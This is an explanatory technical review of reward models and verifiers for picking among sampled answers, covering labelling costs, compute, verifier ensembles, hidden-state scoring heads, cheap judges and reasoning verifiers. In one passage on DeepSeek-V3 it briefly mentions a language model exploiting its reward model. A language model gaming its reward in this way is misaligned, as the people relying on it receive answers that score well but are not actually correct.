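Some labels teach a reward model more than others. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose pairs whose order is still in doubt. For each pair, their method estimates the difference d between the two scores and a margin of error D, and sends the pair with the largest value of

D − |d|

to a human. Suppose one pair has d = 2 and D = 1.5, and another has d = 0.1 and D = 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so the order is already clear. Its value is −0.5. The second pair has a value of 0.4 and gets the label.

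In a simplified case with k unrelated kinds of pair, one of which has a small true difference ε, a method that looks only at the margin of error needs about k/ε² labels, ignoring constant factors, while the new method needs about k + 1/ε². With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Gains were much smaller in tests on a public preference dataset, where the reward model was a single trainable layer on a frozen language model. The reward model was used to pick the best of eight answers, and two larger reward models generally scored its picks higher when it had been trained on the new method's labels than on those from five other labelling strategies. Some of the differences were within the margin of error, and nobody checked whether the picks were correct.

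Raters disagree most on pairs that are close to a tie. If the true difference between two answers is 0.1, raters pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, so it takes well over a thousand labels to be confident which is better. For best-of-N, this effort is mostly wasted because the two answers are about equally good.

Lightman and colleagues used a rule that suits best-of-N better. They labelled mainly the wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highest, like sample F in the six-sample example. To measure the benefit, they used a small reward model to choose solutions and a large one, instead of people, to label them. They estimated that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling at random. If that held for human labelling, about 19,000 labels on solutions selected this way would be as useful as 50,000 on random ones. The rule needs an answer key to find the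 wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues saw no further gain from retraining the selecting model during labelling.

### Whether preference data is the main obstacle

Dagens PS reports that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. This is some evidence for the view, common among developers, that a shortage of human preference data is the main limit on reward models. But the work includes writing difficult questions and correcting answers, so the demand for it does not show that more preference pairs would make reward models better at finding correct answers.

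In subjects where a program can check answers, preference labels are unnecessary. Developers can generate millions of correctness labels, make new ones for each new generator, and focus them on the wrong answers that the reward model currently scores highest. They can also cheaply produce the hundred or so labels that recalibration requires. If the reward model still picks badly, the problem is something other than a lack of labels, such as training answers that differ from the generator's, or questions too hard for the model it was built from.

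When no program can check the answers, as with medical advice or legal analysis, a developer who spends more gets more preference labels, which may reward the wrong things. AI labels are cheap, but the developer cannot tell how often they are wrong without paying experts. The 32-sample test also needs experts, which makes it expensive. With 500 medical questions, doctors would have to judge 16,000 answers. At ten minutes per answer and $180 an hour, that would cost $480,000, and the doctors would not always agree.

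A smaller, affordable test can show whether the reward model helps at all. The doctors judge only two answers per question, the one the model picks and one drawn at random, without knowing which is which. The 1,000 judgements cost $30,000. This test does not measure coverage, so the buyer will not learn how much better a perfect choice would have been. But it should come before any large purchase of preference pairs, because without it the buyer cannot tell whether the new labels improved the model's choices.

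## The memory and computation a reward model adds

A developer pays for labels once, but a reward model uses memory and computation every time it runs. Simple arithmetic gives a good first estimate of both.

### Estimating memory and operations

Most models store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The weights therefore need about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 140 GB for one with 70 billion. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves these figures but can change the scores, so the 32-sample test is worth rerunning afterward.

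The models need working memory in addition to their weights. While a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3.1-8B these take about 0.13 MB per token, so 64 answers of 2,000 tokens need about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. A reward model can use much less, because it can score a few answers at a time and then discard their intermediate results.

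Passing text through a model once takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Sixty-four answers of 2,000 tokens each total 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Parameters | Operations | Relative to writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 64 answers | 8 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Score them | 0.4 billion | 0.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
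| Score them | 8 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Score them | 70 billion | 17.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8.75 |

The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, this work adds about 3% to the rule's estimate at 2,000 tokens and about 50% at 32,000, so the rule underestimates the computation needed for long reasoning.

These figures also suggest a fairer baseline for best-of-N: a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. Scoring 64 answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes as many operations as generating 64 more, so the matching vote is over 128 answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it is over about 620. The reward model may still be the better use of the computation, because majority votes often stop improving early, as they did in the experiments by Brown and colleagues.

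### Why scoring is faster than writing

A generator writes one token at a time, so the device has to read all the weights from memory for every token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A reward model is given the whole answer at once, so the device can process all the tokens in parallel and read the weights once for thousands of tokens.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can read about 3.35 TB per second from its memory and perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reading 16 GB of weights takes about 5 milliseconds and is repeated for each token, so writing one 2,000-token answer takes at least 10 seconds. Scoring that answer with a model of the same size takes about 0.03 seconds.

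The gap narrows when the generator writes many answers in parallel, because it then reads the weights once per step for all of them. At the chip's full rated speed, writing 64 answers would take about 15 seconds and scoring them about 2 seconds. A 70-billion-parameter reward model would need about 18 seconds of one chip's computing time to score them, not much longer than the writing takes, even though it performs almost nine times as many operations. Real systems are slower at both tasks. A verifier that writes out its reasoning loses most of the speed advantage, because it also has to produce tokens one by one.

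### Fitting a second model on the same device

An 80 GB device can hold an 8-billion-parameter generator, the working memory for 64 answers and a reward model the same size as the generator, which together take about 49 GB. A 24 GB consumer card cannot hold both models' weights at once, but it can generate all the answers first, then unload the generator and load the reward model. Moving 16 GB of weights from the computer's main memory takes about a second, which hardly matters for a batch of a thousand questions but delays every reply in a live chat.

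A 70-billion-parameter reward model needs at least two 80 GB devices, even if the generator fits on a small card. This memory requirement is often a bigger obstacle than the number of operations, because someone who lacks the memory cannot make up for it by waiting longer.

### Combining many verifiers and distilling them into one

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, first greatly increased the memory and computation used for verification, then reduced them. Their method, Weaver, combines the scores of 33 reward models and language-model judges, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It turns each score into a vote for or against the answer and gives more weight to more accurate verifiers.

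Weaver estimates these accuracies mainly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all answers are right. Verifier A approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while verifier B approves 80% and 30%. If their errors are independent, both approve an answer with probability

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.39.

Weaver finds the verifier accuracies that best reproduce the joint approval rates of all pairs of verifiers, then uses those accuracies to calculate the chance that an answer is right. If A and B both approve, that chance is 0.36 / 0.39, or 92%.

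Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the share of right answers. However, the researchers also excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, which takes more labels. Weaver also assumes that the reward models' errors are independent, which is doubtful. If ten reward models all penalise hedging, Weaver will tend to count their shared mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

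The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each. The distilled model is described below.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 77.0 |
| Best reward model for each test | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
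| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
| Distilled, trained on 5% of questions | 78.4 | 42.6 | 69.2 |
| Distilled, trained on 20% of questions | 83.9 | 52.7 | 76.8 |
| Distilled, trained on 80% of questions | 91.4 | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.0 |

On MATH500, the best single reward model did slightly better than the whole ensemble. Finding that model required known answers, which a user who runs the 32-sample test on several reward models already has. On the other two benchmarks, combining verifiers added 8 to 14 points over the best single one, which may justify the extra memory and computation.

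To reduce the memory and computation needed, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and answer. After training on 80% of a benchmark's questions, it scored at most 2.4 points below the full ensemble. The remaining 20% of MATH500 is only 100 questions, so a two-point loss there is about two questions. After training on 5% of the questions, the small model was no better than taking a single answer. Distillation therefore suits someone who expects many similar questions and can first run the large ensemble on a sizeable sample of them.

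The claimed saving of 99.97% appears to cover verification alone. The paper puts the total for 100 answers at 35.35 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) with the full ensemble and 1.01 with the distilled model, a saving of about 97%, and both totals seem to include writing the answers. The totals look too high, because a 70-billion-parameter model would have to write about 70,000 tokens per answer to use one exaFLOP. The ratios are more believable, because the distilled model adds 0.57% to the computation used for writing, which matches the rule above for 0.4 billion parameters against 70 billion. The distilled model runs on one GPU, while the researchers used an eight-GPU machine for each 70-billion-parameter verifier.

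A small model can also learn directly from preference pairs. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes models with 400 million parameters that were competitive on reasoning and safety with models over 175 times larger. Each model was specialized for one domain, and averaging their weights did not produce a model that worked well in every domain.

### Reading the generator's own hidden states

The generator has already computed a hidden representation for every token it writes. A scoring head can read these numbers directly, which avoids passing the text through a second large model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built such a head, called SWIFT. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all the layers and computes two numbers from them, a reward rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score for the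 answer is the weighted average

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the head has about 270,000 parameters, so it takes up half a megabyte and adds about one operation for every 30,000 that the generator performs. Training used correctness labels on eight answers to each of 6,000 questions per dataset.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each model picked from 64 answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Eurus is a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues trained further on the same datasets and the generators' answers.

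| Test | One answer | Skywork, 8B | Eurus, 7B, retrained | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.6 | 79.2 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Code comprehension | 47.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 83.2 |

SWIFT had an advantage over Skywork because it was trained with the same kinds of question and the same generator as the test. The retrained Eurus model had this advantage too, but SWIFT still clearly beat it on four of the five tests. Each test had only 500 questions, so the small differences on GSM8K and between SWIFT and Skywork on AQuA-RAT could be due to chance. The main comparison also omits majority vote, which would have shown how much of the gain required scoring the answers.

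One explanation for these results is that hidden states carry information, absent from the finished text, about how certain the generator was. In a preliminary test, a linear classifier using hidden states from a single layer labelled MATH solutions as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising hard questions, which does not help in choosing between answers to the same question. A head of this kind may also share the generator's weaknesses and give high scores to its confident errors.

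*HSRM* (2026) supports the idea that the input matters more than the size of the head. Its 2-million-parameter network reads the generator's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. In 15 of 16 combinations of generator and dataset, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that read only the text. But 55 million parameters is tiny for a model that has to understand mathematics from text, so this is a much easier comparison than the one with Skywork.

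Each head works with only one generator, so a new generator needs a new head. Training one is easy where an answer key exists, but storing the training data can take a lot of space. The states from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B take about 0.27 MB per token, so 48,000 answers of 500 tokens would fill about 6.5 TB. Using only four layers cuts this to under 1 TB, and in three mathematics tests it lowered average accuracy only from 74.6% to 74.5%.

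Users of commercial models usually cannot see the hidden states. Guo and colleagues also trained a version on logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. Some providers have partly exposed these. The logit version averaged 52.8% on MATH, compared with 57.5% for the full version and 52.9% for Skywork. Simpler measures of the generator's confidence don't need a trained head.

### Using a language model's probabilities as the reward

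An implicit reward model also needs no separate scoring head. Its reward comes from the probability that a trained language model gives to the answer:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely, the reward is 0.2.

This saves less than it seems to, because the formula needs probabilities from both the trained model and the reference model. If the trained model wrote the answers, its probabilities are already available, but the reference model still has to process every answer. That takes as much memory and computation as running a conventional reward model of the same size. If another generator wrote the answers, both models have to process them, which takes twice as much.

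Implicit reward models are also worse at recognising a good answer in different words. Razin and colleagues explain why by working out how one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data. In a conventional reward model with fixed hidden representations, the change is proportional to

⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩.

The score rises if the new answer's representation is more aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. Since these representations capture meaning, what the model learns from the two answers can carry over to answers that share no words with them.

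In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two answers contain the same tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer makes alternatives such as "Certainly" less likely on average. Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues showed this with short statements of agreement and disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the conventional models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. The next table shows ranking accuracy in more realistic tests, averaged over six language models.

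| Training data | Test | Conventional | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The third row is an exception relevant to picking correct answers: the implicit models trained on chat were about ten points better on mathematics and code. Part of that test came from the first RewardBench, so the result may partly reflect the difference between human and machine writing described earlier. Implicit models were weakest when wording varied, and best-of-N requires recognising correct solutions in many different wordings, although the researchers did not test best-of-N itself.

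An implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both doesn't explain why it does worse. Researchers tested this by training models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not write a single valid route.

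### Cheap verifiers in training

Using a cheaper language model as the verifier can save far more than these design changes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studied this in training on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. The verifiers were ordinary language models that marked each point as met or not, and the total became the reward. The table gives the cost of marking medical answers.

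| Verifier | Tokens per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17,093 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,498 | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5,514 | $0.45 |
| GPT oss 20B | 6,157 | $0.08 |

Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, mostly because its price per token is higher. It also used 3.9 times as many tokens, partly because it marked one point per call while Gemma marked up to three. At these rates, marking 64 answers to one question would cost about $8.50 with Opus and 3 cents with Gemma. Running Gemma on your own H100 takes about half a second per answer.

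Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with different verifiers and had three expensive models, including Opus and GPT-5.5, score the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave scores averaging 1.0 point below those from the best verifier tested, and marking cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models. The cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy, usually GPT oss 20B, cut the marking cost by 99.7%, with scores averaging 2.7 points below the best. But it lost 6.2 points on the full set of medical questions, where it achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

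The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a model with Opus or GPT-5.5 as the verifier. The experiment therefore shows that some cheap verifiers work about as well in training as the others tested, but not that they match the most expensive ones. A verifier's agreement with the expensive models also didn't reliably predict how well it would work in training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of 0.76 on the hard medical questions, but training with Gemma raised the score from 0.16 to 0.34, while training with Qwen3 8B as its own judge lowered it to 0.08.

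### Why tolerance of errors in training may not help selection

Training can absorb random errors because it averages over many answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with short Python problems. For a random share p of the groups of answers in training, they reversed every test result, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. If A is the correct training signal for an answer, the average signal is then

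(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong on average but still points in the right direction. Qwen3 8B scored 89.0% without errors, within about one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and about two points below it with 30%. The same reversal would be much more harmful in best-of-N, because for one question in five the user would get the answer that should have ranked last, and no later step would correct it.

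The experiment also drew new errors each time a question came up, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated errors can harm training too. When a language model with 4 billion parameters predicted the test results, the best score during training was 70.4%, compared with 90.0% for real tests.

When right answers are rare, random errors also do more harm in best-of-N than in training. Suppose a verifier misjudges 5% of answers, and 4 of the 64 answers to a hard question are right. On average it approves 3.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so a random pick from the approved answers is right about 56% of the time. In training, right answers would still get an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05, which gives the generator a clear signal to learn from.

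## Verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging

A scalar reward model, which returns only a number, uses about the same amount of computation on two solutions of equal length, even if one is much harder to check. A reasoning verifier, also called a generative reward model, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it can use more computation on the harder solution.

The user can score the written verdict as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", but with 64 candidates, many will tie at 1. The user can instead score each candidate by the probability the model gives to "yes" at the point where it states its verdict, which allows finer distinctions.

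The verifier samples its words at random, so two checks of the same answer can disagree. Averaging several checks makes the score more stable. Suppose three checks of answer A give "yes" probabilities of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.07, while three checks of answer B give 0.88, 0.85 and 0.91. The first check of each answer would favour A, but the averages are 0.67 for A and 0.88 for B. Averaging does not remove mistakes the verifier makes every time, as Rahman and colleagues found with votes of 16 checks.

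### One answer, two answers or a whole list

A verifier that judges one answer at a time cannot use the other candidates. Comparing two answers can make an error easier to find, because a contradiction between them shows where to look. Judging every pair among 64 answers takes 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament cuts this to 63, but they have to run in six successive rounds.

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) shows the verifier up to 16 solutions at once and asks for the number of the best one. Choosing among 64 solutions takes only five comparisons, one for each of four groups of 16 and one between the four winners. The verifier can read only a limited amount of text, so it gets a summary of each solution.

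The researchers tested this on 256 competition problems. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and also acted as the verifier.

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.4 |
| Scalar reward model, 72B | 66.8 |
| QwQ judging one solution at a time | 69.1 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4 |
| Coverage | 85.2 |

Eight runs of GenSelect closed 30% of the gap between majority vote and coverage. The scalar model was less accurate than majority vote, which the researchers attribute to its training data being unlike QwQ's solutions.

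The gain from GenSelect seems to come from comparing solutions. GenSelect prompts the verifier to group solutions by final answer, so the verifier might have been counting votes, but a knockout of pairs, in which it never sees more than two solutions, gave the same 72.1% and 73.4%. One GenSelect run got about eight more problems right than judging solutions singly, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

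### ThinkPRM: good results from few step labels

Written checks can also reduce the need for labelled data. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM, a reasoning verifier that judges each step of a solution. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K, the set of human step labels described earlier. They kept 1,000 checks that had the right format, were not too long, and matched the human label on every step. They then trained other models to write similar checks.

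The 1,000 checks cover about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional process reward model from the same starting model on all 712,000 labels. At the earlier estimate of $0.40 per human label, the 8,000 labels would cost about $3,200 and the full set about $285,000.

The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the conventional model by up to 8 F1 points at finding wrong steps on ProcessBench. When the two models helped choose answers to MATH problems by weighted vote, ThinkPRM did as well or better at every number of samples. Its lead was larger outside mathematics, at 8 points on physics and 4.5 on programming. But those tests had only 86 and 200 questions, so the leads amount to about seven and nine questions.

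ThinkPRM does need fewer labels, but this depends on skills that the models already had. It starts from a model that can reason at length, and the 14-billion-parameter version also learned from checks written by a larger model. The conventional model got only a label for each step. The count of 8,000 labels probably also leaves out those that the researchers used only to reject bad checks.

The human labels were still important for quality. When Khalifa and colleagues selected checks only by whether the verdict on the final answer was right, they had 128,000 training checks instead of 65,000, but the verifier was substantially worse. A check, like a solution, can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning.

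### AgentV-RL: checking in two directions with a calculator

A verifier that only writes text can make arithmetic mistakes. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) let the verifier run Python code and had it check each solution twice. The forward check starts from the question and tests whether each step follows from the previous one. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the question. This addresses the weakness described earlier, that a solution can be consistent while ignoring part of the question.

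The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 15,000 example checks, then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more cases, rewarding correct verdicts. The table shows how accurately different models picked from 128 solutions.

| Model that picks the answer | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork outcome model, 8B | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| Outcome model, 70B | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
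| Qwen process model, 7B | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B reasoning, before this training | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline lead of 25.2 points on MATH500 is over the Skywork outcome model. The lead is 8.8 points over the process reward model and 6.6 points over the same language model without the new training. The process reward model did better on GSM8K. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a lead of 6.6 points there is a difference of two problems. The table does not include majority voting, so it does not show how much of the accuracy required a verifier.

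Each full check used an average of 8,349 tokens, compared with 2,560 for the untrained model, and took 2.7 times as long. It also ran Python code an average of 1.6 times. A version without Python still clearly beat the untrained model, so the checking procedure and the training produced much of the gain.

Written checks can also help the generator correct its answer. After one round of feedback from AgentV-RL and one revision, accuracy on MATH500 rose from under 50% to 84.2%, higher than the 79.0% from choosing among 128 solutions. But a verifier that can solve the problem may give the generator the answer. If the verifier is the stronger model, it makes sense to have it solve the problems directly and compare the results.

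### Why AI developers have adopted written judgements

Several developers of large open models now use reasoning verifiers in training. DeepSeek adopted them in stages. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks for mathematics and code, and a reward model for other tasks. The preference data for the reward model included the reasoning behind each reward, to make the reward model harder for the language model to exploit.

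*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training method that drops scalar reward models entirely. Rules and test cases still judge tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the language model being trained also serves as a generative reward model, scoring its own answers against a rubric. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together.

DeepSeek gives two main reasons for switching from scalar reward models to a judge that writes out its reasoning. Scalar models need large amounts of human labelling, while the new method needs only a small, varied set of labels. The judge can also use the language model's full reasoning ability, which DeepSeek says makes the scores more robust. DeepSeek's section on the change includes no measured comparison with a scalar model, so it gives little evidence of how much the change helped.

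*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines rewards from exact checks with the model's critiques of its own outputs against rubrics. When no exact check exists, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Replacing its rule-based answer checker for science and mathematics with a model-based one raised results by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps.

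Judging an answer is much easier with the correct answer in hand. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek researchers report that their 27-billion-parameter generative reward model judged answers with over 90% accuracy when they supplied the correct answer. That answer isn't available to someone choosing among samples for a new question.

All these systems produce rewards for training, so the developer runs the checks only during training. A user who picks answers with a reasoning verifier has to run new checks for every question. Using the generator as its own judge saves the memory a second model would need, but the judge may miss the same kinds of errors that the generator makes.

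### What the same amount of computation buys

The main argument against reasoning verifiers is that the same computation could instead produce more answers to vote on. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) reports that these verifiers need up to 8 times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and are only slightly more accurate with 128 times as much. It also finds that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. If these are rates of exponential growth, a budget increase that doubles the checks per solution should raise the number of solutions roughly three- to fourfold.

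A small scalar model may improve on voting while using much less compute than a verifier that writes out its reasoning. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a reasoning verifier with 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generated the solutions, using up to 16,000 tokens for each. On AIME 2025, the compute required for 32 solutions was as follows.

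| Task | Operations | Relative to writing |
|---|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Score them with the scalar model | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Check each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.55 |

The scalar model was useful only in combination with voting. Majority vote solved 66.6% of the problems with 32 solutions, best-of-32 solved 60.8%, and a weighted vote solved 68.8%. The best result, 69.1%, came from a rule that averages the scores of the solutions sharing an answer and then penalises rare answers:

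adjusted score = average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of solutions with that answer, N is the total number of solutions, and α is 0.5. In the original six-sample example, this gives 0.36 for the correct answer, 18, and 0.46 for 20, so the polished solution F is still chosen. With α = 1, the correct answer scores 0.14 and 20 scores 0.01, so 18 is chosen. The penalty therefore has to suit the scale of the scores.

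The reported gain of 5.1 points over majority vote is the largest at any number of samples. With 32 samples the gain was 2.5 points, which is less than one problem on average because AIME 2025 has 30 problems. The paper's narrow error margins reflect repeated draws from the same solutions and leave out the uncertainty from having so few problems. But the same rule also gained 2.1 points on the science questions of GPQA, which makes it less likely that the improvement was luck.

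The scalar model also had favourable training data, because it was trained on solutions by ten models, including the generator used in the test. A scalar model trained on another generator's solutions might do worse, as the 72-billion-parameter one did in the GenSelect experiment.

Heimdall works best with two checks per solution. Even then, the scalar model with voting was more accurate for total budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about the computation needed to write 35 solutions. Above that, extra solutions improved accuracy little, and Heimdall's checks became the better use of computation. With one check per solution, Heimdall stayed less accurate than the scalar model at every number of solutions up to 128.

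The scalar method's lead depends heavily on the time allowed. On one H100 chip, it led by 15.3 points with 13.8 minutes per problem but by only 2.8 points with 15.7 minutes. By the paper's timings, Heimdall can check only one or two solutions in 13.8 minutes, while the scalar method can choose among about 16. In 15.7 minutes, Heimdall can check four. The 15.3-point lead therefore mostly shows that a verifier needs several solutions to choose from.

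Toshniwal and colleagues found more favourable results for written judgements. They compared a majority vote over 2N solutions with N solutions followed by N runs of GenSelect. The table shows the percentage of their competition problems that each method solved and the difference in percentage points.

| Generator and N | Vote over 2N solutions | N solutions, N selections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
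| QwQ, N = 4 | 66.4 | 69.5 | +3.1 |
| QwQ, N = 8 | 66.8 | 69.5 | +2.7 |
| QwQ, N = 16 | 68.0 | 71.9 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, N = 4 | 82.8 | 82.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, N = 8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, N = 16 | 84.4 | 87.1 | +2.7 |

GenSelect won in five of the six comparisons. The budgets match in the number of texts the model generates but not in operations, and GenSelect also requires the model to process the solutions, which must be complete first. More selection did not always help. With DeepSeek-R1, 64 solutions and 32 repeats of the tournament took 288 selections but reached the same 87.1% as 16 selections.

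The two papers disagree partly because they use verifiers differently. Heimdall writes at least one long check for every solution, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of solutions. One GenSelect tournament over 64 solutions needs only five long checks, plus the summaries, and it still beat majority vote by 3.7 points. The objection that these verifiers use too much compute is therefore much stronger against judging solutions one at a time than against judging them in groups. Neither paper compares GenSelect with a small scalar model trained on the generator's own solutions, which is the comparison a user with a fixed budget most needs.

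### How written checks go wrong

A reasoning verifier can fail to return a verdict. When Khalifa and colleagues used ordinary reasoning models as judges, many checks had no readable verdict. The models sometimes ignored the required format, tried to solve the problem from scratch, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. With one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones often ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Training on the 1,000 good checks mostly fixed the problem of unreadable verdicts, though QwQ-32B-Preview produced slightly more of them afterwards.

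The user has to decide how to count a verifier's verdict that can't be read. Counting it as "no" will penalise right answers that take a long time to check, so it is safer to run the check again.

Changing a few words in the verifier's prompt sometimes moved the F1 score by 3 to 4 points, about half of ThinkPRM's largest lead over the conventional model. A comparison between two verifiers can therefore depend on which one has the better prompt, and the choice of prompt needs the same held-out test as the choice of selection rule.

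A verifier can be overconfident even when it follows the right format. Its reasoning usually favors one side before it states a verdict, so the probability of "yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1. If nearly every accepted answer scores 0.99, the scores barely help to rank them, and a weighted vote becomes a majority vote among them. Averaging several checks helps, and the calibration methods described earlier can correct the level of the scores. Khalifa and colleagues also found that after ThinkPRM marked one step as incorrect, it was more likely to reject later steps, so one mistaken rejection can lead to others.

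A verifier that compares answers may also favour those in a certain position in the list. For their final results, Toshniwal and colleagues shuffled the solutions before each of the 32 runs and took a vote. With two answers, the user can ask in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons, but without it the order in which the generator wrote the answers could decide the result.

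### Writing a check only when the first verdict is unsure

Many comparisons are easy, and a long check of them wastes computation. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, have a 14-billion-parameter model first name the better of two answers, A or B, in a single token. The confidence of this first verdict is

c = |log(P(A) / P(B))|.

If c is at least 5, which means odds of at least about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%, the first verdict stands. Otherwise, the model writes out a comparison and gives a second verdict. In training, the researchers forced the first verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in another, and rewarded only the final verdict, so the model had to learn to correct a wrong first verdict.

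The table shows ranking accuracy on three benchmarks of answer pairs.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Written comparison when unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Written comparison every time | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

CAMEL kept about 70% of the average gain from always writing out its reasoning when it did so only when unsure. The best scalar model in the paper, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 79.7%. The version of CAMEL that always writes beat it by 3.2 points, which is the paper's headline result, and the selective version beat it by 1.4.

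The forced first verdicts may matter less than Zhu and colleagues suggest. A model trained without them averaged 82.7% when it always wrote a comparison, almost the same as CAMEL's 82.9%.

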